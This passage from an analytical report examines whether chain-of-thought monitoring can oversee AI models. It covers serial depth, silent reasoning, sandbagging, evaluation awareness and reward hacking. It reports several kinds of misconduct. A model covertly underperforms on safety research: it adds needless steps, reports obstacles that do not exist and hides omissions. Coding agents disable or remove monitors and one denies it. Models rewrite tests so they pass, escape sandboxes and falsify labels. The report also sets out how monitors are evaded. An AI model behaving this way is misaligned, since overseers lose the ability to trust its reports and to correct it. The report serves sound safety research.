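In an ordinary Transformer, longer reasoning adds almost nothing to the opaque depth, because a monitor can read every token. In a latent-reasoning model, opaque depth grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning, so the necessity argument fails almost completely. This assumes that nobody can read the latent steps. If researchers learned to translate them reliably, the opaque depth would fall.

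### A version that developers can apply before training

This measure depends on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that they have no precise definition. They suggest testing whether a reader who sees only the tokens can answer questions about the model's reasoning. Alternatively, they suggest asking what training shaped the tokens to do, since tokens that a model learned by imitating human writing are likely to keep human meanings. The first method requires a finished model to take part in tests, which brings back the original difficulty for a developer who doubts the model's aims. The second requires examining only how the developer built the model.

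Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, take the second way. They work at Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI models safely even if the models are misaligned. In their version, which they call NLS depth, a point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model began by learning to produce human-understandable material at that point. This can be ordinary text, but also code or images.
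- The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that early training. It can't use newly invented tokens or raw lists of numbers.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal activity.

A developer can check all three from the architecture, the training plan and the intended use, before spending anything on training. The group also gives a formula for the depth of a standard Transformer, in which d is the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes on, S is the length of the text, and the logarithms are rounded up:

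NLS depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

For the imaginary model in the table, this gives 100 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 8,200. If the same model reasoned through 1,000 latent steps instead of writing, its NLS depth would be about 8.2 million. Notes and messages to other AI agents add nothing to the figure as long as they are in text, because a monitor can read each one.

Depth has grown slowly in models whose designs are public. No open model with a written CoT has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any secret model had more than twice that depth. Looped Transformers are the harder cases. They run the same layers several times before producing a token, so a block of 60 layers that runs twice has about the same depth as an ordinary stack of 120, and developers could add more loops.

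Sheffield and colleagues mention press reports that Astra may be a model of this kind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The Redwood group thinks Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. That would be a big increase, since depth had barely changed in years, but tiny next to the thousandfold increase that latent reasoning could bring.

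### What depth leaves out

Depth limits how many consecutive steps a model can run unread, but not how much the model can achieve with them. Within a depth of 8,200, a model can do billions of calculations in parallel and draw on everything it has memorised, and better training can teach it to use the same steps more efficiently. Some researchers have trained models to do several steps of their usual written reasoning within one forward pass. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this doesn't raise NLS depth, although less of the reasoning appears in writing.

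The measure can also be too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, has an unusually high NLS depth for its number of layers. The Redwood group attributes this to a flaw in its own definition, which counts a long run of trivial calculations as a long run of thinking.

A low NLS depth also does not show that the tokens keep their ordinary meaning. If reinforcement learning gradually turned a model's CoT into gibberish, its NLS depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues designed the measure this way because nobody can know before training how readable a CoT will be. They present it as a supplement to direct tests of monitorability and of what models can do without a CoT.

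Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn on theoretical grounds that transformers can hide messages in ordinary-looking text in ways no reader could detect, and they expect that a model trained specifically to do this would eventually succeed. They also observe that reasoning training has so far shaped the CoT less than the original training on human writing, and that this could change if developers greatly scaled up reasoning training.

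### How much models can do without writing

UK AISI tested how much models can do silently by giving them maths problems and not letting them write any working. 凤凰网科技 reports that Astra solved problems that would take a student who is good at competition maths an estimated 40 minutes. The best model the institute had tested before could manage only problems that would take such a student an estimated 6 minutes.

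A rise from 6 minutes to 40 with a single model is large, but it does not mean that Astra can silently do 40 minutes' worth of step-by-step reasoning. A student spends much of that time on false starts and on trying one method after another, while a model can explore many methods at once or recognise a problem that resembles one it has seen. Skill at maths problems may also be a poor guide to skill at planning a data theft, which involves guessing how people and systems will react.

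Still, the figure raises the difficulty at which the necessity argument begins to apply. Suppose for the moment that planning and maths are equally difficult for a model, and that a harmful plan takes about 20 minutes of hard thinking. Astra could work it out silently, whereas the earlier models would have had to write some of it down. A plan that takes a week of thinking would still be far beyond what any of these models could work out silently.

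A network's depth sets an upper limit on how many sequential steps it can run without writing them out, and test results set a lower limit on what it can do with those steps. A model's true silent ability lies somewhere between the two, and the gap is wide. Nobody can tell from a depth of 8,200 whether it is enough for a 40-minute problem or a 4-hour one.

### Why silent ability is growing

OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle by Wang, Low and colleagues, cited in the previous section, examined four things that could affect how monitorable a model is. These were pretraining (the first stage, when a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on data written by other models. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. Because monitorability is hard to measure directly, the researchers tracked two proxies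 for it, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability.

They found that no-CoT capability improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity for several generations of models on one set of text. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the newest models' to a choice between 2.2.

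It makes sense that models with better perplexity are also better at reasoning without a CoT, because pretraining partly trains that skill. A model has to predict each token in a single forward pass, without writing notes first. When a text states a problem and immediately gives the answer, the model can predict the answer well only by working it out silently. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability, and concludes that improvements in perplexity make models harder to monitor through their CoTs.

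A correlation across generations of models should be read with care, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once. Wang, Low and colleagues found that some changes to architecture also improve no-CoT reasoning, and draganover cites the reports of looping in Astra as an example. Astra's leap in no-CoT reasoning could therefore have come from better pretraining, more depth, or both. OpenAI was quite confident that architecture had not caused Astra's rise in controllability, but controllability is a separate ability, so this doesn't settle what caused the leap in no-CoT reasoning.

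If pretraining is a main cause, ordinary progress weakens the necessity argument as a side effect. A developer can avoid latent reasoning and still have a useful product, but would find it much harder to give up better prediction, the source of most of a model's general ability. Wang, Low and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their CoTs as developers scale up.

One way to slow this down is to use a smaller model that reasons at length. Earlier research at OpenAI, as Инк describes it, found that such a model can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor. But long reasoning takes more computing power and time, which adds up for a company that answers millions of requests.

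The researchers call their two measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its working, and in that case a monitor loses nothing. Инк also reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their CoTs were no better at evading monitors. A high no-CoT score therefore shows that a model no longer has to write out its reasoning on tasks of a certain difficulty, but whether it still does so when it has the choice depends on its habits.

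### Harms that need little reasoning

Even if the necessity argument held perfectly, it would cover only harms that require long reasoning, and some serious harms don't. A bookkeeper with authority to sign payments can empty the firm's account with one signature, without writing out a plan. Similarly, a model needs fewer steps to cause a disaster when it already has more authority. Korbak and colleagues expect this problem to grow as people routinely trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks.

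The size of the gap therefore depends partly on what the developer allows the model to do. A model that can only suggest changes to a program has to do a lot of planning before it can cause serious harm. If the same model can delete a company's records with a single command, it doesn't need that planning. The necessity argument could hold in the first case but not in the second.

Financial Express reports that in OpenAI's tests of Astra, some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings consisted only of tool calls (the commands through which a model acts on other software), with no written reasoning. This is consistent with the necessity argument, even though an attack seems like a hard task, because commands are tokens too. Transformers must pass long reasoning through written tokens of some kind, but those tokens need not be in the CoT. A model that runs a command, reads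 the result and then picks the next command is using the commands and their results as its working memory. A monitor must read these as well as the CoT to have a chance of following the reasoning.

UK AISI tested a monitor that saw only models' actions as they tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, got out without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, according to 凤凰网科技. That figure excludes the 64% of all runs in which it refused. For earlier models the rate was below 15%. But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated series of actions. This fits the basic idea behind the necessity argument, that long and complicated harms are harder to hide than short ones, but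 it also shows how much the short ones matter. UK AISI similarly concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning.

### Innocent working with a hidden purpose

A more difficult objection is that, even on long tasks, the architecture forces some of the reasoning into writing but doesn't determine which part. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a CoT could contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays inside the network.

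The incriminating part of a plan may be short. Suppose the bookkeeper wants to steal by moving money through a dozen accounts. The sums are long, so they have to go into the notebook, but the decision to keep the difference takes no calculation and can stay in the bookkeeper's head. An auditor sees pages of transfers that look like an ordinary reconciliation. Similarly, a model planting a security flaw in a program has to work out how the program behaves, and an honest model fixing the program would do the same work. The dishonest step could be a single choice at the end about which of two versions to keep.

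One good reply is that a harmful plan usually needs extra reasoning that honest work doesn't, because the model has to work out what the overseers will check and how to get past them. Another is the experimental evidence that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, from stress tests by Emmons and others at Google DeepMind and by researchers at METR. On tasks that models could do well only with a CoT, the models struggled to evade a monitor without performing worse.

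These results are encouraging, but they come from models that are less able than Astra to reason silently. Astra's own failure to hide its working on a hard maths problem is more recent, though it was a favourable case for the monitor because a page of algebra is obvious in the middle of an unrelated job. Working that served both an honest and a dishonest purpose would not stand out in this way.

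The necessity argument is therefore strongest when a harm requires a lot of reasoning that the model's honest work doesn't. To apply it to a particular danger, a developer has to show that this extra reasoning exceeds what the model can do silently. The architecture sets only a very loose upper limit on silent reasoning, so in practice the developer has to rely on tests without chain of thought, in which the model could be sandbagging.

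## The view that a misaligned model can spoil the tests

The inability argument and the necessity argument both rely on tests that a model could fail on purpose. Sceptics object that a developer can't rule out such sandbagging without knowing something about the model's aims, and the tests were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### A reason to fail

Suppose the firm wants to know whether its bookkeeper could keep a convincing false notebook, and asks the bookkeeper to try. An honest bookkeeper who is bad at forgery would produce a clumsy fake. A thief who is good at it would produce one too, on purpose, because a convincing fake would make the firm hire stricter auditors. The firm therefore can't tell from a clumsy fake which kind of bookkeeper it has.

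A model that can hide its reasoning might gain by deliberately failing a test of that ability. If it fails, the developer will trust the monitor and may give the model more authority. To tell this model apart from one that really can't hide its reasoning, the developer has to know whether it would fail on purpose, which depends on its aims.

The developer could try to collect evidence of alignment first, but some of that evidence comes from reading CoTs. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on internal coding tasks, it used the model's CoT to judge whether the behaviour was misaligned. It is circular for a developer to trust the CoT because the model seems aligned, and to think the model is aligned because its CoT shows no apparent misalignment.

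Other evidence of alignment comes from models' actions and doesn't depend on the CoT. OpenAI also gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a honeypot nearby, a tempting target outside the assignment. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. But a misaligned model that recognised the test could pass it by leaving the honeypot alone, which takes no special skill. Tests of values are therefore at least as open to this objection as tests of ability, so establishing alignment first doesn't avoid it.

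To spoil a test of hiding on purpose, a model needs three things:

1. It must recognise the test, or at least respond to the test's instructions differently from how it would act for its own purposes.
2. It must see that a reassuring result would serve its aims.
3. It must underperform without anyone noticing.

The first is not very demanding in the existing tests of CoT controllability. Hardly anyone outside a test tells a model to write its reasoning in alternating capitals, so a model could do badly whenever it gets such an instruction. The second is the most demanding, because the model must have aims that conflict with the developer's and some understanding of what the developer will do with the result.

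### Can anyone show inability without a circle?

A reader raised this problem with Anthropic researchers who had published tests for sabotage by advanced models. The reader doubted that a test that looks only at a model's inputs and outputs could deal with a model that might sabotage the test itself, unless the researchers made further assumptions. The reader also asked whether anyone could show, without circular reasoning, that a model was not powerful enough to do this.

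One of the researchers replied with a rough argument. Before testing, they train the model not to refuse, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. They also check this training on a model they have deliberately trained to sandbag, and their results indicated that it could no longer sandbag effectively afterwards.

The reply partly avoids the circularity, because the researchers know that their practice model is sandbagging and can see whether the training stops it without having to trust the model. But they must assume that a model which learned to sandbag by itself would respond to the training in the same way. The researcher also conceded that the check had not covered the sabotage tasks they most wanted to make claims about, because they had developed the tests in parallel. Future versions would have to include those tasks or show that the results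 apply to them. Hidden reasoning is a further difficulty, because training a model to hide its reasoning might teach it something it couldn't do before.

Schulz wants to build safety arguments on CoT monitoring but accepts much of the sceptics' case. Schulz's preferred test of whether a model can hide its reasoning gives the model increasing amounts of help, ending with reinforcement learning that rewards it for getting past the monitor. Schulz thinks current models may already be able to sabotage every stage but the last. Even in the last stage, a model might use exploration hacking, which means avoiding the actions that training would reinforce. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries, so a model that never tries to hide its reasoning gets no better at it. Schulz therefore regards such a test as a possibly critical weakness until someone can reliably detect or prevent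 sandbagging.

### What a pass is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the model's willingness to hold back. Let a "pass" be the reassuring result, in which the model fails to hide its reasoning. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate models are hiders, meaning that they can hide their reasoning from a monitor and would do so if it served their aims. The other 900 pass 95% of the time, which gives 855 passes. If *q* is the share of hiders that pass, then by Bayes' rule:

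chance that a model that passed is a hider = 0.10*q* / (0.10*q* + 0.90 × 0.95)

| Share of hiders that pass | Hiders that pass | Other models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is a hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| 95% | 95 | 855 | 10% |
| 100% | 100 | 855 | 10.5% |

All the inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If hiders nearly always give themselves away, a pass lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 0.6%. If hiders pass as often as other models, the developer learns nothing from a pass. If they always pass, a pass raises the estimate very slightly, because other models sometimes fail by accident.

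More tests help only if a hider's results vary by chance. If each hider had an even chance of passing each of five independent tests, a model that passed all five would have about a 0.4% chance of being a hider. But suppose half of the hiders sandbag successfully every time and the other half always get caught. A model that passes one test again has a 5.5% chance of being a hider, but a model that passes all five has a 6.7% chance. The chance rises because all 50 successful hiders remain, while some of the other models have failed a test.

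The developer doesn't know *q* and can't measure it by testing ordinary models, because nobody knows which of them are hiders. The 10% starting figure is also a judgement about alignment. If the test is worthless, a developer who wants the risk to be 0.6% must rely entirely on evidence about the model's aims to show that it is that low. But a test is worth something whenever hiders pass less often than other models, so sceptics need to argue that real hiders would usually pass, not just that one could.

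### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model mentions in its CoT that it might be in a test. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra did so in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work on which OpenAI based the simulation. In its own tests, Apollo Research found rates of 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. The trend seems to have continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

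These figures cover only what the models wrote down. Transformer, a news site, pointed out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors did, so it may recognise tests more often than its chain of thought shows.

A model may notice a test without changing its behaviour, though. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious misalignment flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set of tasks. If Astra had been behaving well only when it noticed a test, its advantage should have shrunk. The comparison is rough because the full set produced only 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. It also doesn't account for cases where a model recognised a test without writing that down.

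Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises, and Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and it correctly spotted some of the simulation's inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. UK AISI had not determined whether this was the case when OpenAI published the results. It noted that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated and then gone beyond their assignments.

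### Acting on it

OpenAI calls it oversight gaming when a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. To look for it, OpenAI had another model read the CoTs from runs in which the tested model had behaved well, because gaming in those runs would create false confidence. Astra's rates of gaming were higher than Sol's in some cases and lower in others. OpenAI treats runs with gaming much like an exam in which the student has seen the questions beforehand. It warns that the method can't establish cause, since it relies on interpreting what the model wrote.

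Changing what a model believes about monitoring gives more direct evidence. UK AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, and 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI's example was a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI found a similar effect in Astra when it instructed the model to attack the honeypot described above and had a monitor read only the CoT. The monitor caught every successful attack when OpenAI didn't mention it to Astra, but substantially fewer when OpenAI did, even without asking Astra to hide anything.

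If a model writes less when it knows about a monitor, a test that doesn't mention monitoring will make its CoT look more informative than it is in use, where the model knows about the monitor. This can happen even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. But the effect is not consistent. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge and mentioned that its reasoning was monitored, the monitor caught about as many cases as it did without that mention.

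The Decoder reports that models in the CoT-Control study had slightly more control over their CoT when told they were in a test, and that telling them about monitoring had a smaller effect. A sandbagging model should have shown less control when it knew about the test. This is modest evidence that those models weren't sandbagging, though some may have recognised the test before being told.

### Underperforming without getting caught

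Astra's ability to hide deliberate underperformance from a CoT monitor already weakened the inability argument. The details are even more relevant to the sceptics' case because they suggest that a monitor with more to read would often miss the underperformance too.

On the multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, instructions to sandbag lowered both Astra's and Sol's accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI showed the full record of the runs, with the instruction to sandbag removed, to the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice. That layer caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model, even when OpenAI had not asked the models to conceal it. A deliberate wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks much like a mistake.

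The same monitor did somewhat better on software tasks, which leave more to inspect, but it still caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught 2.1%, and a separate monitor that saw only the CoT caught none. Sol did not sandbag on the software tasks even when told to. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

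OpenAI then tested whether a model could manipulate a monitorability test. It gave Astra and Sol programming tasks that invite cheating, told them to be either more or less monitorable, and counted how often a monitor noticed cheating in their CoTs. The instructions made little difference to Sol. Astra became less monitorable when told to, but seemed unable to become more monitorable.

This is partly reassuring. A model could get a falsely high score by writing more revealing CoTs than usual during the test, but Astra apparently couldn't do this. However, a model could get the same result by behaving normally in the test and being less open afterwards, and OpenAI showed that Astra can become less open when instructed. OpenAI itself sees some potential here for misaligned models to lead it to false conclusions. But in all these sandbagging experiments, the model was following instructions.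 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly cautions that most of its findings on monitor evasion come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade.

### Underperformance that nobody asked for

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI began to notice that Astra was doing poor work on some safety projects without telling them. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. One project, on measuring sabotage by models, made no progress for days with Astra, then advanced quickly when the researcher switched to another model.

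OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks and published the results on 4 November. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese press account, the two tasks in each pair differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. The researchers scored the work against a checklist that the model couldn't see. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Sol's results were essentially the same for both.

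The researchers then removed different kinds of run to see what accounted for the gap:

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose CoT stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose CoT expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The third row matters most for monitoring, because a monitor that caught every written decision to withhold help would have accounted for very little of the gap. Most of the gap came from runs in which the CoT expressed some ethical doubt but no decision to do worse work. As quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI says that in most of the sessions where its researchers first noticed the behaviour, its monitors did not flag it as misalignment. The last row shows only an association between the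 doubts and the poor work, since removing the runs with doubts may also have removed the tasks that were most sensitive in other ways.

The same thing was occasionally visible in everyday use. In 0.25% of employees' safety and alignment requests, Astra wrote in its CoT that it would withhold help without telling the user, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. Ethical doubts appeared in 7.9% of the safety and alignment requests and 2.9% of the capabilities requests. OpenAI thinks the 0.25% may be a lower bound, because most of the underperformance in the experiment occurred without a written decision.

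A misaligned model could spoil tests that it helps to build, though sceptics usually imagine it as the subject of the test. IT之家 describes a case in which Astra was working on an experiment that trained a model to evade monitoring. Astra left out a code fix because it might have helped the experiment, and didn't disclose the omission. In other cases, it filtered out some samples from a safety evaluation. If a developer uses such a model to build monitorability tests, the tests may be worse than they look, whichever model they are for. An attack might fail to get past a monitor only because the assistant hadn't built it properly.

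Apollo saw models openly falsify data labels in a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol, the older model, did so in 36 of 100. Sol had shown no gap in OpenAI's study but was far worse than Astra on this task, so the evidence does not show a steady decline in honesty from older models to newer ones.

### A strategy or a scruple

None of these cases shows a model faking a monitorability test to protect a long-term plan. OpenAI searched many CoTs and found no evidence that Astra was underperforming to conceal its abilities, influence decisions about its release or strategically obstruct safety research. Its best guess is that Astra was being too cautious. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits that explanation well. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher quoted by thezvi, suggests that the model finds some of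 these tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, also thinks that safety research resembles the requests models have learned to refuse, but not closely enough to trigger an outright refusal.

This explanation makes the behaviour less sinister but not acceptable. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help.

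Training may have encouraged the covert response. The gap was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points. OpenAI found that, in one test, one of the graders used in that training scored quiet underperformance more favourably than open refusal or full help. It has not established that this grader was the cause. If it was, Astra could have learned to underperform covertly without working out what it would gain by doing so.

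The study therefore supports the sceptics by showing that a model can selectively do worse work, unprompted, and that monitors can miss it. It leaves open whether the model recognised a test and saw an advantage in a misleading result. But a test can mislead a developer even if the model did neither. A model that disapproves of hiding its reasoning might not try hard when a tester asks it to, and so look less able to hide it than it is. Such disapproval evidently didn't stop Astra from scoring high on CoT controllability, so this is more of a worry for tests that look like real misconduct.

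Incidents at OpenAI in October came closer to the sceptics' fear, because the agents acted against monitoring itself. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), one agent, based on GPT-6.1 Sol, suppressed alerts from a misalignment monitor while doing ordinary engineering work. Another, based on Astra, removed a monitor from a system it was rebuilding, then denied it when the user asked. Each had reinterpreted an instruction in a way that seemed to permit the change, and neither was attacking anything. OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or have a tendency to evade it.

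Taylor, a researcher at UK AISI writing in a personal capacity, gave a more reassuring view in May 2026, four months before Astra came out. Taylor wrote that when AI systems deliberately do bad things, people can usually catch them, either through CoT monitoring or because the systems admit it. Taylor added that this might be because oversight is easier today than it will be with more capable models.

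The lack of evidence for a strategic motive is hard to weigh because OpenAI looked for one mainly in the CoT, and a model that met all three conditions for spoiling a test would try to keep its motive out of the CoT. OpenAI accepts that it can't rule out motives that Astra didn't write down. To investigate the October incidents, it plans to compare paired tests, rerun the agents from the point where they made their decisions, and examine their internal activity, which could reveal something the agents left out of their CoTs.

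## The view that monitorability depends partly on the model's dispositions

The necessity argument applies only to tasks too long for a model to do silently. On all other tasks, what a monitor can read depends on the model's propensity to think out loud, which is its tendency to write down reasoning it could have done silently.

On the fourth view, monitorability on these other tasks therefore depends on a disposition. A disposition need not be a value, since a model might be open out of habit without caring about honesty. But developers learn about habits much as they learn about values, by watching what the model does and judging whether it will keep doing it in situations nobody has tested.

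### Why habit matters more as silent reasoning improves

For *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. They concluded that today's oversight depends on properties that AI systems merely happen to have, and they identified more than twenty ways it could get worse. Some come from training, because several of these properties are likely to erode as developers scale training up. Others come from new designs, such as memories stored as lists of numbers instead of text, or models that keep learning between uses. Taylor and colleagues expect monitorability based on necessity to decline.

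A small calculation shows what this does to the importance of habit. Suppose that a share *n* of the harmful acts a model might attempt needs written reasoning, and that the model writes its reasoning down in a share *p* of the rest. A monitor then has something to read in this share of cases:

*n* + (1 − *n*) × *p*

If *n* is 80%, a very open model (*p* = 90%) gives the monitor something to read in 98% of cases and a very reticent one (*p* = 10%) does so in 82%, so the model's habits make little difference. If the model gets better at reasoning silently and *n* falls to 30%, the figures become 93% and 37%. These numbers are invented, but the influence of *p* always grows as *n* shrinks.

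Models are often only weakly disposed to disclose their reasoning when they can reach an answer without writing it out. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian press round-up, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. A model needs hardly any reasoning to use a hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

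The reason a model writes in place of its real one can also mislead a monitor. Exame reports that in a UK AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of its violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it could also read the full CoT. Nobody has explained the drop in detection, and OpenAI did not publish the number of cases. The two models are also closely related and may share blind spots. Still, a monitor that trusts a plausible explanation can do worse than one that never sees it.

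### Models that admitted to cheating

The best-known evidence that a model can misbehave and still be candid about it is from early 2025. OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced reasoning model on programming tasks, and rewarded it when a set of automatic tests passed. The model found ways to pass the tests without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking, and mostly wrote openly about this in its CoT. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used an older model, GPT-4o, to monitor for these hacks. On the two most widespread ones, the monitor caught 95% of cases when it could read the CoT as well as the actions, but only 60% from the actions alone.

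They then trained a less advanced model on similar tasks. The model could edit the tests, although they had instructed it not to. By about halfway through training, a monitor that read only the CoT caught nearly all of the cheating. In a second run, the model earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no alarm. This model cheated less and solved more problems properly. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. In one example, the CoT listed possible causes of the fault and files to check, and the model then rewrote a test so that it always passed.

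This can happen without any plan to deceive. The penalty applies only to cheating that the monitor notices, so a model can avoid it either by not cheating or by not mentioning the cheating. Training reinforces whichever of these the model happens to try, and in this experiment it reinforced both.

Baker and colleagues note that the hacks were simple enough to carry out without writing about them, and that complicated hacks might be much harder for a model to hide. Their result therefore concerns tasks where monitorability depends on habit. They also found that a little pressure on the CoT at first produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. But they could tell when concealment began only because they had a separate way to count the cheating, which developers usually lack. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore advised developers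 against putting strong pressure on the CoT.

A candid CoT can be informative even when the model behaves well. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes a CoT in which Google's model decided against tampering with a compiler because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The action was fine, but a developer would not want to rely on that reason when no researcher was around.

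### What a penalty did to one of Google's models

Google later saw a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the changes over the course of training:

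- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the CoT.
- Features of the solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80. A developer who tracked hacking by counting the telltale words would have thought it had fallen by more than half, when it had increased.

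Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader was not shown the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google uses its monitors to find and repair training tasks that a model can cheat on, according to the passage that thezvi quotes. Even this slightly discourages models from being open about cheating. If developers repair only the flaws that a monitor reveals, the remaining flaws are more often ones that models exploit without mentioning it, and training keeps rewarding them for doing so. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility about OpenAI's practice but had no evidence that it had done any harm.

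### Losing candour without any penalty on the reasoning

In both cases, training graded the CoT. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, asked what happens when training grades only the output but rewards the wrong thing. Developers can hardly avoid such errors on complicated tasks, where no automatic grader is perfect.

They used three open-weight models and three tasks. For each task they wrote a true reward, which matched the instructions, and a misspecified reward, which favoured something else:

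- **Length.** The instructions set a word limit. The misspecified reward went to answers that exceeded it.
- **Judging.** The model scored two answers that people had liked equally. The misspecified reward favoured the answer written by a Gemini model over the one written by a Claude model.
- **Coding.** The instructions asked for a correct program. The misspecified reward went to programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

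They trained one copy of each model on the true reward and another on the misspecified one, then gave both copies the same questions so that the monitor couldn't succeed just by spotting a planted hint that the model had repeated.

The copies with the misspecified reward cheated 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the others, but the monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating. In the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times that amount. In some of the coding runs, the CoT shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor helped a little with length and coding but not with judging, where the CoTs rarely discussed the bias.

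Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models mainly reason about what is in the prompt, while training separately shapes what they produce. Monitorability stayed low on average when they removed the word limit from the instructions, so the explicit contradiction was not essential. The CoTs were uninformative, but the results don't show that the models were trying to hide anything. Taylor, in a personal note published with *Loss of Oversight*, observes that misbehaviour is usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of it. Even an honest model won't report a bad habit it doesn't know it has.

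Yan and Hewitt then tried to restore candour without correcting the reward. They showed another model high-scoring and low-scoring answers from the first round of training and had it propose eight descriptions of what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most improved an untrained model's score, since a description that helps a model earn the reward probably describes the reward accurately. They trained the original model again with this description in half of its prompts, and taught it to produce the resulting CoTs even without the description.

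The table averages the results over the three models. The monitor's score is the share of CoTs it flagged from models trained on the misspecified reward, multiplied by the share it did not flag from models trained on the true reward. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags half of the CoTs at random scores 0.25.

| Task | Cheating, ordinary training | Cheating, with description | Monitor's score, ordinary training | Monitor's score, with description |
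|---|---|---|---|---|
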